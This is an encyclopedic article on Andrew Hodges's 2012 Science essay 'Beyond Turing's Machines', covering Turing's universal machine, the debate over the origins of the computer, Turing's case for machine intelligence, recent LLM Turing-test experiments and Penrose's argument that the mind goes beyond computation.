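# Andrew Hodges's "Beyond Turing's Machines" (Science, 2012)

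## The essay and its case for the universal machine

*Beyond Turing's Machines* is a short essay by Andrew Hodges, published in the journal *Science* on 13 April 2012 (volume 336, pages 163–164). It marked the centenary of the birth of Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who gave computation its modern definition, was the chief scientific figure in Britain's wartime codebreaking, and later argued that a computer could rival the brain. Hodges asks which of Turing's achievements was the most fundamental and what Turing left for later science to take up. *Science* printed the essay beside Robert French's "Dusting Off the Turing Test", an essay on whether huge stores of recorded data might let a computer pass for a person in conversation.

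Hodges is best known for *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, the biography he published in 1983, but he is by profession a mathematical physicist at Oxford. In the front matter of Cooper and Hodges's *The Once and Future Turing* (2016) his main research is given as fundamental physics, "as a colleague of Roger Penrose". Penrose, who supervised Hodges's doctorate, holds that the mind does something no computer can do, and the essay gives that theory a friendly hearing near its end. Hodges wrote other pieces for the centenary too. His own list, *My publications on Alan Turing*, has a comment in *Nature* from February 2012 and an article in *IEEE Spectrum* from June. (The list has the *Science* essay on page 136, a slip for 163.)

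Hodges opens *Beyond Turing's Machines* by ranking the universal machine above Turing's other achievements, even the codebreaking, and traces its power to the idea that instructions are themselves data. The next two points come from a published abstract of the essay, not Hodges's own wording: Turing defined what is computable and suggested that mathematical steps that follow no rule might correspond to mental intuition, and in 1950 he argued that if the brain's action is computable, a computer can reproduce it. Hodges then recalls that Turing thought chaotic effects in the brain would not prevent a computer from simulating it, but suggested in a 1951 radio talk that quantum mechanics might. Hodges adds that quantum computing has not changed Turing's picture of what is computable, though various thought experiments do go beyond it, and Penrose's theory would put something uncomputable into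 the laws of physics. He ends by asking whether computation with discrete symbols gives a complete account of the physical world and, if not, where it fails.

### What a Turing machine can and cannot do

The Turing machine, defined in Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), is an idealised device with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads, erases and prints one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up in the table what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next. Hodges explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that Turing had in mind a person calculating by rule. Each table defines a different machine and is, in modern terms, a program.

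A number is computable if some Turing machine, starting with an empty tape, can print its digits one after another without end. A machine whose only rule is to print a 1 and move right computes 0.1111…, and a machine with a longer table of rules can print the digits of π. In both cases, a finite table determines an infinite string of digits.

Turing then found a way to write any machine's table as a string of symbols, which can go on a tape, and to turn that string into a whole number, the machine's "description number". A universal machine is a Turing machine whose own table is elaborate enough to let it read another machine's table from the tape and do, step by step, what that machine would do. One such machine can therefore compute everything computable, and its user gives it a new task by changing only the tape.

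Because every machine has a whole number, all the machines, and all the numbers they compute, fit into a single list. The real numbers do not fit into any such list, so almost all of them are uncomputable, meaning that no Turing machine prints their digits. Turing also found a definite question that no machine can answer. He called a machine circle-free if it goes on printing digits for ever, and circular if it prints only finitely many. No machine D can decide, for every description number, whether the machine it describes is circle-free.

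Suppose that D exists, and that all the machines print binary digits. Then someone could build a further machine, E, which starts with *n* = 1 and works like this:

1. E runs through the whole numbers in order, applying D to each, until it has found the *n*th description number that belongs to a circle-free machine. Call that machine S*ₙ*.
2. E imitates S*ₙ*, just as a universal machine would, until S*ₙ* has printed its *n*th digit.
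3. E prints the opposite digit (1 for 0, or 0 for 1), adds one to *n* and starts again.

If the first four circle-free machines began 0110…, 1100…, 0011… and 1010…, E would pick out the digits 0, 1, 1, 0 along the diagonal and print 1001. E can never get stuck, because there are infinitely many circle-free machines to find and each eventually prints the digit E needs. E therefore prints digits for ever, which makes it circle-free, so it must appear in the list, say as S*ₖ*. When E reaches *n* = *k*, it has to find the *k*th digit of S*ₖ*, which is its own *k*th digit, and print the opposite. If that digit is *d*, then *d* = 1 − *d*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so D cannot exist.

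D is the only suspect part of the construction. Without it, E could start each machine and wait, but would have no general way to tell a slow machine from one that will never print again. The sequence of digits is still definite even though no machine can print it, and Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing*, gives it as Turing's explicit example of a number that one can define but not compute. Textbooks now tend to ask whether a machine ever halts, but Hodges thinks this reformulation has no fundamental significance. Turing used the result to settle a problem of David Hilbert's, by proving that no general method can decide, for every mathematical proposition, whether it is provable.

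The 1936 paper contains a positive discovery (one machine can do everything computable) and a negative one (some things are not computable), and press coverage of the essay focused on the negative one. Michael Moyer, in Scientific American's *Will Computers Ever Know Everything?*, reported Hodges as arguing that Turing's greatest contribution was to define the limits of what computers can "know". Hot Air's *Will computers ever know everything?* (2012) repeated this ranking on 13 April. But Hodges opens the essay by ranking the principle of the universal machine first. Moyer may have based his reading on the closing question, which is about limits. The difference matters for judging the essay because the limit is an undisputed theorem, whereas Hodges's claim for the universal machine is partly historical.

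### Instructions as data

The blog post *Turing Test* reprinted the two paragraphs in which Hodges makes that claim. He contrasts the universal machine with the big calculators of the 1930s, which did arithmetic by following instructions from a separate source, such as a roll of punched paper. In a universal machine, the instructions are on the same tape as the data and consist of the same kind of symbols, so the machine can read both in the same way. Hodges writes that this "put logic, not arithmetic, in the driving seat". Arithmetic becomes one of many things that instructions may call for.

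Hodges then turns to 1945, when Turing set out to design an electronic computer, the ACE, for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Hodges presents the ACE as a practical version of the universal machine. Its instructions could operate on other instructions and produce new ones. Any known process could be coded and run on this one machine, which could also do part of the coding. He concludes that all computing has followed Turing's lead.

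Turing's ACE plan supports Hodges's account of what Turing foresaw. Turing wrote that programming need never become drudgery, because the machine itself could do any part of the work that was "quite mechanical". Hodges adds in his 2007 paper that Turing planned to have the ACE translate instructions from a more convenient notation into its own code, as a compiler does today. To let a calculation branch according to its results, Turing proposed to "pretend that the instructions were really numbers". Other experts were slow to see how wide a range of tasks one machine could do. As late as 1956, Howard Aiken, who built relay calculators at Harvard, wrote that it would be an amazing coincidence if the logic of a machine for differential equations also suited a machine for making out department-store bills.

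### Who originated the computer?

In *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014), which looked back on the centenary celebrations, the historian Thomas Haigh traced the modern computer to John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) rather than to Turing. The draft set out a plan for a successor to the ENIAC, an electronic calculator then under construction at the University of Pennsylvania. Its title page is dated 30 June 1945 and bears only his name, though how much von Neumann owed to the ENIAC engineers is still in dispute. According to Haigh, historians agree that the draft inspired the whole first wave of modern computers, and Turing designed the ACE only after reading it.

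Haigh also compares the contents of the two papers. Von Neumann's draft describes a large electronic memory whose numbered cells hold both instructions and data, and instructions that consist of an operation code followed by an address. Turing's 1936 paper has none of these features. It shows only that one machine can imitate another, and does not describe a machine that alters its own instructions. Von Neumann let a program change the address in an instruction but not the operation, so neither document contains the unrestricted self-modifying program that he is supposed to have taken from Turing. This is a strong argument against treating the draft as Turing's paper in electronic form. It is a weaker argument against Hodges, who credits the 1936 paper with the idea that instructions are data and introduces instructions that operate on instructions only when he discusses the 1945 plan.

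The philosopher Jack Copeland, in HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing*, argues that the fundamental conception was Turing's and that von Neumann acknowledged it. Von Neumann praised Turing in 1946 for proving that a single fixed machine can do the work of all the others, and he returned to the result in a lecture three years later. He clearly admired the theorem, but on neither occasion did he mention taking a design from it. A typescript of three lectures, probably from the summer or autumn of 1945, is stronger evidence. In it von Neumann explains the universal machine clearly and concisely, so he certainly understood it at about the time he was working on the EDVAC. He also remarks that the analogy with a real high-speed computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. He made no use of Turing's machine in his writings on computer design from 1945 and 1946.

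Turing said little more about the connection himself. In the 2007 paper, Hodges concedes that anyone who wants to call Turing the father of the computer must acknowledge that he "made little of his paternity". The ACE report recommended von Neumann's draft and did not cite *On Computable Numbers*. Turing mentioned the computer's roots in logic only briefly in a 1947 talk to mathematicians. In 1950 he even said that all the essential ideas were in Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that kept its instructions separate from its data. The first semi-popular British book on computers, published in 1953, gave him a joking glossary entry under "Türing machines". Hodges finds this silence odd because the ACE plan plainly depends on treating programs as data.

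In a note drafted while planning the ACE, Turing wrote that his 1936 design stored everything along a single line of tape, so the time needed to reach an item grew with the amount stored, and the design could not be used unchanged in a practical machine. Leo Corry, in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, rightly quotes the note as evidence that the 1936 machine was not a blueprint. But Turing was also comparing his new computer with the old idea, and by 1947 he was calling such computers "practical versions of the universal machine". Corry observes that Hodges is more careful in the biography than in his later statements. In the biography, Hodges found "not a shred of direct evidence" that Turing was thinking of building a universal machine in 1936. According to Edgar Daylight, Hodges also credited the ENIAC engineers Presper Eckert and John Mauchly in that book with the idea of storing instructions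 inside the machine, and left open whether Turing had influenced von Neumann.

Hodges gives his standing reply, without naming Haigh, in *Who Invented the Computer?*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook on his website. He thinks the quarrel comes from a deeper disagreement over whether the computer belongs to a list of physical objects or to the history of logical and scientific ideas. He takes the second view, on which Babbage's engine and the ENIAC were not computers in the modern sense because they kept programs and numbers apart, and Turing alone in 1945 grasped that one machine could serve for all tasks. This is a fair answer to someone who counts only working hardware, but Haigh's argument does not depend on hardware, since von Neumann's draft is also a set of ideas and came before Turing's report. Hodges also says that Turing's plan was independent of the EDVAC proposal, which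 is hard to reconcile with the fact that Turing's report tells its readers to consult von Neumann's. Hodges can still defend a weaker claim, that Turing had his own route to the universal computer, through the 1936 paper and his wartime experience of electronics, and saw further than von Neumann into what software would become.

The statement that all computing followed Turing's lead is right if it means that computers turned out to be the kind of machine he had described, but the documentary evidence is against reading it to mean that the engineers of the 1940s got the idea from him. Hodges came close to the first reading in a centenary article for *ERCIM News*, where he wrote that the universal machine had been vindicated only recently, as general-purpose chips took over one function after another. He called the prospectus for software the most powerful part of Turing's 1945 plan, and added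 that it had never really been followed up.

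## The view that a computer could do what the brain does

Turing promoted the ACE for its practical uses, but Hodges (2000), in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, thinks that Turing was more interested from the start in simulating the brain. By 1945 Turing seems to have believed that a computer could do whatever the brain does in thinking. His last major work in logic before the war had left open the possibility that a computer could not.

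### Intuition in 1939

That work was his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), published as a journal paper in 1939. In it Turing divides mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is the ability to make spontaneous judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning. Ingenuity is the ability to arrange propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps. For example, a mathematician may simply see that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, and later write out a proof. The proof still depends on intuitive judgments, but these are less open to criticism.

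A formal system reduces the need for intuition by fixing the rules of inference in advance. Some mathematicians had hoped that a finite set of rules could replace intuition entirely. Kurt Gödel ended that hope in 1931 by showing that any consistent formal system of arithmetic has a true sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove.

A mathematician who trusts the system can therefore see that its Gödel sentence is true, and Turing studied what happens when the mathematician adds that sentence as a new axiom. The stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, which the mathematician can add in turn, and so on through an infinite series of systems and beyond it. Ordinals are numbers that mark places in such a series, including places that come after infinitely many others. In the resulting "ordinal logics", intuition is needed only to recognise that a given formula stands for an ordinal,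 and every other step is mechanical. Turing found no way to remove this remaining need for intuition, and he believed that no formal logic could do without intuition entirely.

Turing did not claim that the brain does something uncomputable, and he did not explain what happens in the brain when a mathematician sees a truth. Hodges reads him as leaving the possibility open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges adds that Turing at this time accepted the intuitive recognition of truth "without criticism", which is a little too strong. Turing wrote that intuitive judgments are "often but by no means invariably correct", so he had already conceded that humans are fallible, and his post-war argument would depend on this point.

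### The change of view

In his 1983 biography, Hodges wrote that Turing's interest shifted from what machines cannot do to what they can when he completed *On Computable Numbers* in 1936. Hodges moved the shift to about 1941 in a short book of 1997, and kept that date in his Hamburg talk of 2000. By 1941 Turing was leading the attack on German naval signals at Bletchley Park, where mechanical methods were outdoing human guesswork. Machines carried out some of these methods, and people following fixed procedures carried out others. Turing's technique of adding up the "weight of evidence" for a hypothesis turned a kind of expert judgment into arithmetic. He also began to talk to colleagues about machines that could play chess.

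In *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, Hodges (2008) finds two more clues in *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. Turing wrote that until 1940 people had known only machines suited to simple, repetitive jobs. He also illustrated the usual meaning of "mechanical" with a quotation from a Dorothy Sayers book that he had been reading at Bletchley in 1941.

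This evidence is circumstantial, as Hodges recognises. Turing wrote very little about his own intellectual development, and Hodges only ever says "probably". The evidence for the earliest and latest possible dates is firmer. Turing treated intuition as indispensable in the thesis, and in the ACE report of 1946 he suggested that a machine might show intelligence at chess. A date of 1941 is consistent with both documents, but so is 1943 or 1944.

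In the 1948 report, Turing held that intelligence needs discipline, which any programmed computer has, and "initiative", which replaced his earlier idea of intuition. Like intuition, initiative is what the mind uses when it follows no apparent rule, but it requires no uncomputable steps. Turing thought it could arise in a machine whose detailed workings nobody had planned, and he sketched networks of simple logical units that a teacher could train, as well as a search modelled on evolution. On this view, someone following no conscious rule may still be carrying out a computation.

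### The argument of 1950

Turing made the case to a wider public in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His argument depends on the discrete-state machine, which moves in steps between a finite number of distinct states. His smallest example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of them. A table of six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever setting, gives the wheel's next position. The Manchester computer, which Turing was then programming, was also a discrete-state machine, with about 2 to the power of 165,000 states.

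Turing never set out his argument about the brain in steps, but Hodges's reading of the paper comes to this:

1. The part of the brain's action that matters for thought is equivalent to the action of some discrete-state machine.
2. A finite table, giving the next state and the output for every state and input, describes any such machine completely.
3. A universal machine with that table, enough storage and enough speed can do whatever the machine in the table does.
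4. So a suitably programmed computer can reproduce the part of the brain's action that matters for thought.

The second and third steps are mathematics, and nobody disputes them. The argument does not require the brain to be built like a computer, with a central processor that takes instructions one at a time. Hodges emphasises that it also does not use the full range of what is computable. A machine with finitely many states needs no unlimited tape, so thought would involve only a tiny part of what Turing had defined as computable in 1936.

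The argument therefore depends on its first step, and Turing gave little direct support for it. He admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and spent much of his paper answering objections. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hodges calls the claim more a hypothesis, "even a manifesto", than something Turing argued for in detail.

Turing estimated how much storage a computer would need to do what the brain does. Published estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he inclined to the lower end. He thought most of this held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if a computer needed more than 10⁹ to converse convincingly. That is 125 megabytes, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine. Writing a program to fill that storage was the harder problem. At Turing's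 own rate of a thousand digits a day, it would take sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to write a simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and then educate it.

### Chaos and random choices

Turing himself raised the most obvious objection to the first step, that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine". A slight difference in the size of an impulse arriving at a nerve cell can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. Elsewhere in the paper he gives a more dramatic example of this effect, which scientists now call chaos. Moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later or misses him. Discrete-state machines do not behave like this, because their states are too far apart for a small error to turn one into another. A computer can record the state of a brain only to a limited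 number of decimal places, and in a chaotic system the rounding error grows until the simulation behaves differently from the brain.

Turing's reply was that the computer does not have to match the brain event for event. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities and so gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would give as the value of π. But it could pick at random from a range of plausible answers:

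| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Random choices could stand in for chaotic effects in the brain in the same way. They would not let the computer do anything uncomputable either, since Turing thought that the digits of π, which a Turing machine can print, would work as well as throwing a die.

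Turing knew more about such approximations than the paper shows. Hodges points out in the *Science* essay that Turing was also founding a new branch of mathematical biology at the time and was one of the first people to simulate physical systems on a computer. Still, in his 2007 paper Hodges calls the argument "sketchy" and notes that Turing was vague about randomness.

Turing's reply is enough for his purpose, even if it is sketchy. A stray electron may change what someone later says, but it leaves that person's knowledge and habits much as they were. A computer that says what the person might well have said has reproduced the ability to think, even though it can't predict what the person will actually say. The reply would fail if thinking depended on the fine detail that chaos magnifies. Even Penrose agrees with Turing here, since Hodges notes that he too has argued that chaotic dynamics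 are "useless" to the brain. Penrose appeals instead to quantum mechanics, which Turing did not mention as a difficulty in this context until his 1951 radio talk.

### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem seems to give a different reason for rejecting the first step. If a mathematician's brain were a machine, its rules would amount to a formal system with a Gödel sentence that the machine could never prove. But according to this objection, the mathematician can see that the sentence is true.

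Turing gave his earliest answer in the ACE report, where he wrote that a machine could probably play very good chess if its users accepted "occasional serious mistakes". The remark can't have made sense to anyone who read it there. He explained it in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

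Under the theorem, a system that never contradicts itself must leave some questions unanswered. A machine that guesses, and sometimes guesses wrong, need not leave any unanswered. It cannot get every answer right, but the theorem puts no limit on how intelligent it may otherwise be. Human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try out new techniques, so Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He thought that mathematicians and computers both judge truth by computable procedures that sometimes fail, and that the computer need not fail more often.

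In 1950 Turing added two replies. The first was that people who cite the theorem have asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. The second was that anyone who finds a question that a machine answers wrongly has outdone only that machine, and another might have answered correctly.

These replies show that Gödel's theorem alone does not prove minds superior to machines. They do not show that a mathematician's judgments are computable, which the first step requires. They also depend on taking human error seriously, and Penrose, who builds his own case on Gödel, denies that it matters. Turing himself became less assertive after 1950, which Hodges thinks "marked the peak of his dogmatism about machine intelligence". In a 1954 article Turing concluded from Gödel's theorem that people need "common sense" to interpret axioms, and this time he did not add that a machine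 could have it.

### The Turing test since 2012

Hodges traces the imitation game, now called the Turing test, back to the 1947 plea for fair play. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer to work out which is which. The test connects the argument about the brain to the question of whether machines think. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine could equal the brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written them. Turing answered that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, and that people avoid endless argument through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He allowed that consciousness is mysterious but did not think the mystery had to be solved before deciding whether machines think.

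In his *Science* essay, Hodges presents the argument that a computer could do what the brain does and leaves the Turing test to Robert French's companion piece. Turing warned about machines gaining power in a 1951 talk, which Copeland reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, but the abstract, opening and closing page of Hodges's essay contain no such warning.

French had once argued that a clever interrogator could always identify a computer by asking about things that people know from having a body. His example in 2012 was to ask what happens when you press your palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn. A machine without hands couldn't try this itself, but French now thought it might learn the answer from data. He asked readers to imagine a record of everything they had ever said, heard, read and seen, along with similar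 records for millions of other people. One researcher had already recorded some 200,000 hours of his infant son's life. With software able to analyse such records, French suggested, a machine might build a network of associations close enough to a human one to pass the test. In a press report, *AI to Pass Turing Test soon?* (2012), the computer scientist Satinder Singh was cautiously optimistic. He thought that large volumes of data might be the source of a flexible intelligence, but that a machine would also need curiosity and drives of its own.

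Large language models, which learn to produce text from the statistics of enormous amounts of writing, have since put a version of French's idea to the test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for a randomised experiment whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Two of the models played both with and without instructions to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human this often:

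| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 with the persona was judged human more often than the actual humans were. Without the persona, it did not do statistically significantly better than ELIZA. The persona changed how the model presented itself, not what it knew, so the test measured manner at least as much as intelligence.

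Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time, so the prediction came true about 25 years late. But *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well models can imitate particular people, rightly separates that forecast from Turing's criterion. The criterion was whether interrogators go wrong as often with a computer as they do when a man pretends to be a woman.

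The interrogators rarely tried anything like French's finger puzzle. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or used familiar tricks for making a chatbot drop its instructions. French's older advice to interrogators may therefore still be good, though most do not think to follow it.

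*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication of the Jones and Bergen experiment in which 205 online workers played 396 games of 15 minutes each, three times the original length. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa, with both models using the persona. The extra time did not bring them above chance, though GPT-5's margin was smaller than GPT-4.5's had been. Because the model and the time limit changed together, the replication cannot show which change reduced the margin.

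Temtsin and colleagues also ran their own test with no time limit, arguing that Turing never set one for the game. They added the game between a man and a woman as the benchmark. In 37 trials with a computer, only one participant mistook the machine for the human, and the researchers concluded that claims of a pass are premature. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and interrogators in the five-minute games also had little trouble identifying GPT-4o. The result is therefore only a weak reason to doubt what newer models can do, though it is a good reason to drop the time limit in future tests.

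Turing wrote that only waiting and then doing the experiment could give his view really satisfactory support. Experiments have now provided that support for conversations of up to a quarter of an hour. They support his forecast about machines, but not the first step of the argument about the brain. A language model does not copy the workings of a nervous system, so its success leaves open whether everything the brain does is computable. Success also came at a larger size than Turing expected. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which would take up 400 times the storage he allowed even if each were a single binary digit.

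## The view that physics or the mind goes beyond computation

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Turing named a condition the brain must meet if a computer is to imitate it. He also mentioned an argument that the brain cannot meet this condition. Hodges makes the condition the turning point of his essay, where he moves from the brain to physics.

### The 1951 radio talk

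Most of the talk repeats Turing's 1950 argument, but he also listed the assumptions in it that a critic could reasonably challenge. The computer would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine, and the brain's behaviour would have to be "in principle predictable by calculation". Turing said that nobody knew how to do such a calculation, and that the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had even argued that the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics made it impossible in theory. That principle limits how exactly anyone can know the state of a particle.

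Turing had known this idea since his youth. Barry Cooper's *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) quotes what Turing wrote in about 1932 to the mother of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died two years earlier. Turing told her that scientists used to think complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would reveal its whole future, but that nobody can know the exact state of atoms and electrons. He suggested that the will controls "the action of atoms probably in a small portion of the brain". According to Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Turing chose von Neumann's new book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics as a school prize that year.

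In the *Science* essay, Hodges writes that Turing suggested in a 1951 talk that quantum mechanics might make it impossible to simulate the brain. Hodges was more careful in his 2007 paper, where he stressed that Turing states no view of his own, attributes the objection to Eddington and presents it as "almost fanciful". The text of the talk favours the 2007 reading. A few minutes after mentioning Eddington, Turing said he was inclined to believe that someone would find a program that made a computer behave like a brain.

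Hodges takes the remark seriously because, as he writes in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?* (Hodges 2002), it is the only sentence in all of Turing's work that points towards something physical that a Turing machine may be unable to reproduce. He adds that Turing answered the objection from chaos by saying that random choices would do instead, but did not answer this one that way. But Turing came close to that answer later in the talk. He said that a computer that imitates a brain must seem to have free will, and proposed giving it a roulette wheel or radium to make its behaviour unpredictable. Then he said that even this was unnecessary, since a machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Radium decays by a quantum process, so he thought that, at least for this purpose, an ordinary program could stand in for quantum chance.

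A letter Turing wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951 is better evidence. Gonçalves (2024) publishes it as a new discovery in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. Turing told Worsley she would find no essential difference between brains and computers in the behaviour of nerve cells. As long as random processes describe what is known about a nerve cell, he wrote, a bigger and faster computer could "calculate random samples" of what any mechanism built from such cells would do. He had given the same reply in 1950, and his repeating it only weeks after the broadcast suggests that Eddington's objection did not trouble him much at the time.

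This is a good reply to Eddington. Quantum mechanics gives a probability for each possible outcome, and a computer can pick outcomes with those probabilities. Anyone who argues that quantum mechanics makes the simulation impossible therefore has to claim that the outcomes are not really random, as Penrose does.

### Turing's late work on measurement

Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system changes. Between measurements its wave function, the mathematical description of its state, changes smoothly and predictably. When someone measures the system, the wave function jumps to one of several possible results, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this jump wave-function reduction. They have no agreed account of when it happens, or even of whether it really happens. As Hodges pointed out in his Hamburg talk, the unpredictability in Eddington's argument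 must come from reduction, and reduction is what Turing was studying in 1953 and 1954. (Quantum computers as people now design them get their power from the predictable rule.)

Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and former student, described the work in a letter just after Turing's death. The physicist Steve Hsu reprinted part of the letter in *Turing and wavefunction collapse* (2012). The central result, which Gandy called the "Turing Paradox", is that a system stops changing if someone observes it often enough.

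Suppose that a photon's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates, turns steadily from vertical to horizontal in one second. After it has turned through an angle θ, a measurement finds it vertical with probability cos²θ. If the result is "vertical", reduction puts the polarisation back to exactly vertical and the turn has to start again. With *N* evenly spaced measurements, the photon turns through only 90°/*N* before each one, so the chance that every measurement finds it vertical is cos²(90°/*N*) multiplied by itself *N* times:

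| Measurements in the second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "vertical" every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

When the interval between measurements is short, halving it cuts the chance of a change within each interval to about a quarter but only doubles the number of intervals. The total chance of a change therefore falls by about half, and it approaches zero as the measurements become more frequent.

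Gandy and Turing put this paradox to one or two theoretical physicists, who "rather pooh-poohed it", arguing that nobody can observe a system continually. Physicists now call it the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Hsu thinks the paradox disappears once measurement is understood in modern terms. The effect is also computable, since every figure in the table comes from a cosine. It shows how much depends on what counts as a measurement, which the textbooks of Turing's day did not settle.

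Turing seems to have wanted a replacement for quantum mechanics. He told Gandy that his own attempt "won't really work", and joked that he would make do with about a hundred dimensions instead of the usual infinity. Hodges suggested in 2002 that Turing was probably trying to make quantum mechanics fully predictable, which would have closed the gap in his argument about the brain. If so, he was heading in the opposite direction from Penrose, but Hodges concedes in the 2007 paper that nobody can tell where the work was leading.

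### Penrose's argument

Penrose starts from mathematics and reaches physics only at the end. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, considers statements that some particular computation will never stop. Fermat's Last Theorem is a statement of this kind, because it amounts to saying that a search for a counterexample would go on for ever. His argument runs:

1. Suppose that an algorithm, A, captures every method by which human beings can establish such statements.
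2. Mathematicians who trust A must also trust that its rules never lead to a contradiction.
3. Gödel's theorem then gives them a further statement of the same kind, G, which is true if A is trustworthy but which A cannot establish.
4. Their trust in A therefore tells them that G is true, so A did not capture all their methods after all.

Penrose concludes that human understanding is not computable. He considers three objections. The first, Turing's, is that mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose replies that they can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is the ideal of truth they measure themselves against. The second is that the brain's algorithm would be too complicated for anyone to construct its G. Penrose answers that size makes no difference in principle, just as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes covers primes too large for anyone to write down.

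Penrose takes the third objection more seriously, as Gödel did. Mathematicians might be running an algorithm they do not know, in which case they could not construct its G. Penrose replies that natural selection could hardly have produced such an algorithm, since it would have been no use to our remote ancestors. He gives Goodstein's theorem as an example of what the algorithm would have to handle. The theorem concerns sequences that start from a whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after, and so on. Starting from 4, the sequence goes 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an unimaginably long time, but by Goodstein's theorem every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this, yet mathematicians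 can see that it is true.

This last reply is by far the weakest part of the case. Mathematicians prove Goodstein's theorem with infinite ordinals, and a computer can check the proof in a formal system stronger than ordinary arithmetic. The example shows that mathematicians aren't confined to one set of axioms, but nobody had claimed they were. Evolution also didn't have to produce an algorithm for advanced mathematics. It could have produced a general but imperfect ability to reason, which people then developed through education. Aaronson (2026) writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that most experts reject Penrose's conclusion, and he rejects it too.

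If Penrose is right about understanding, the rest follows fairly naturally. He holds that brains obey the same laws as everything else, so some law of physics must be uncomputable. The equations physicists already have seem to be computable, which leaves laws that nobody has discovered, and the obvious place to look is the gap between the two rules of quantum mechanics. He proposes that reduction is a real event that needs no observer. An object that is in two places at once, in the quantum sense, settles into one of them after a time of roughly

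τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Moving more mass further apart makes E_G larger and the time shorter.

In standard theory, chance decides which place the object ends up in. Penrose thinks that in a brain some uncomputable process decides instead. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff locate it in microtubules, protein tubes inside nerve cells, and call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR. On their account a moment of consciousness occurs when reduction happens at many sites together, changing the strength of connections across large areas of the brain. Penrose admits that he does not know the new law in detail. He called the idea a "leap of imagination" in Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), and he was still defending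 it in 2024, in a conversation that appears in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*

The formula gives the time at which reduction should happen but not the outcome, so Penrose could be right about gravity even if the outcomes were purely random. In that case, Turing's method of random samples would work as well as before. The uncomputable part of the theory rests entirely on the argument from Gödel.

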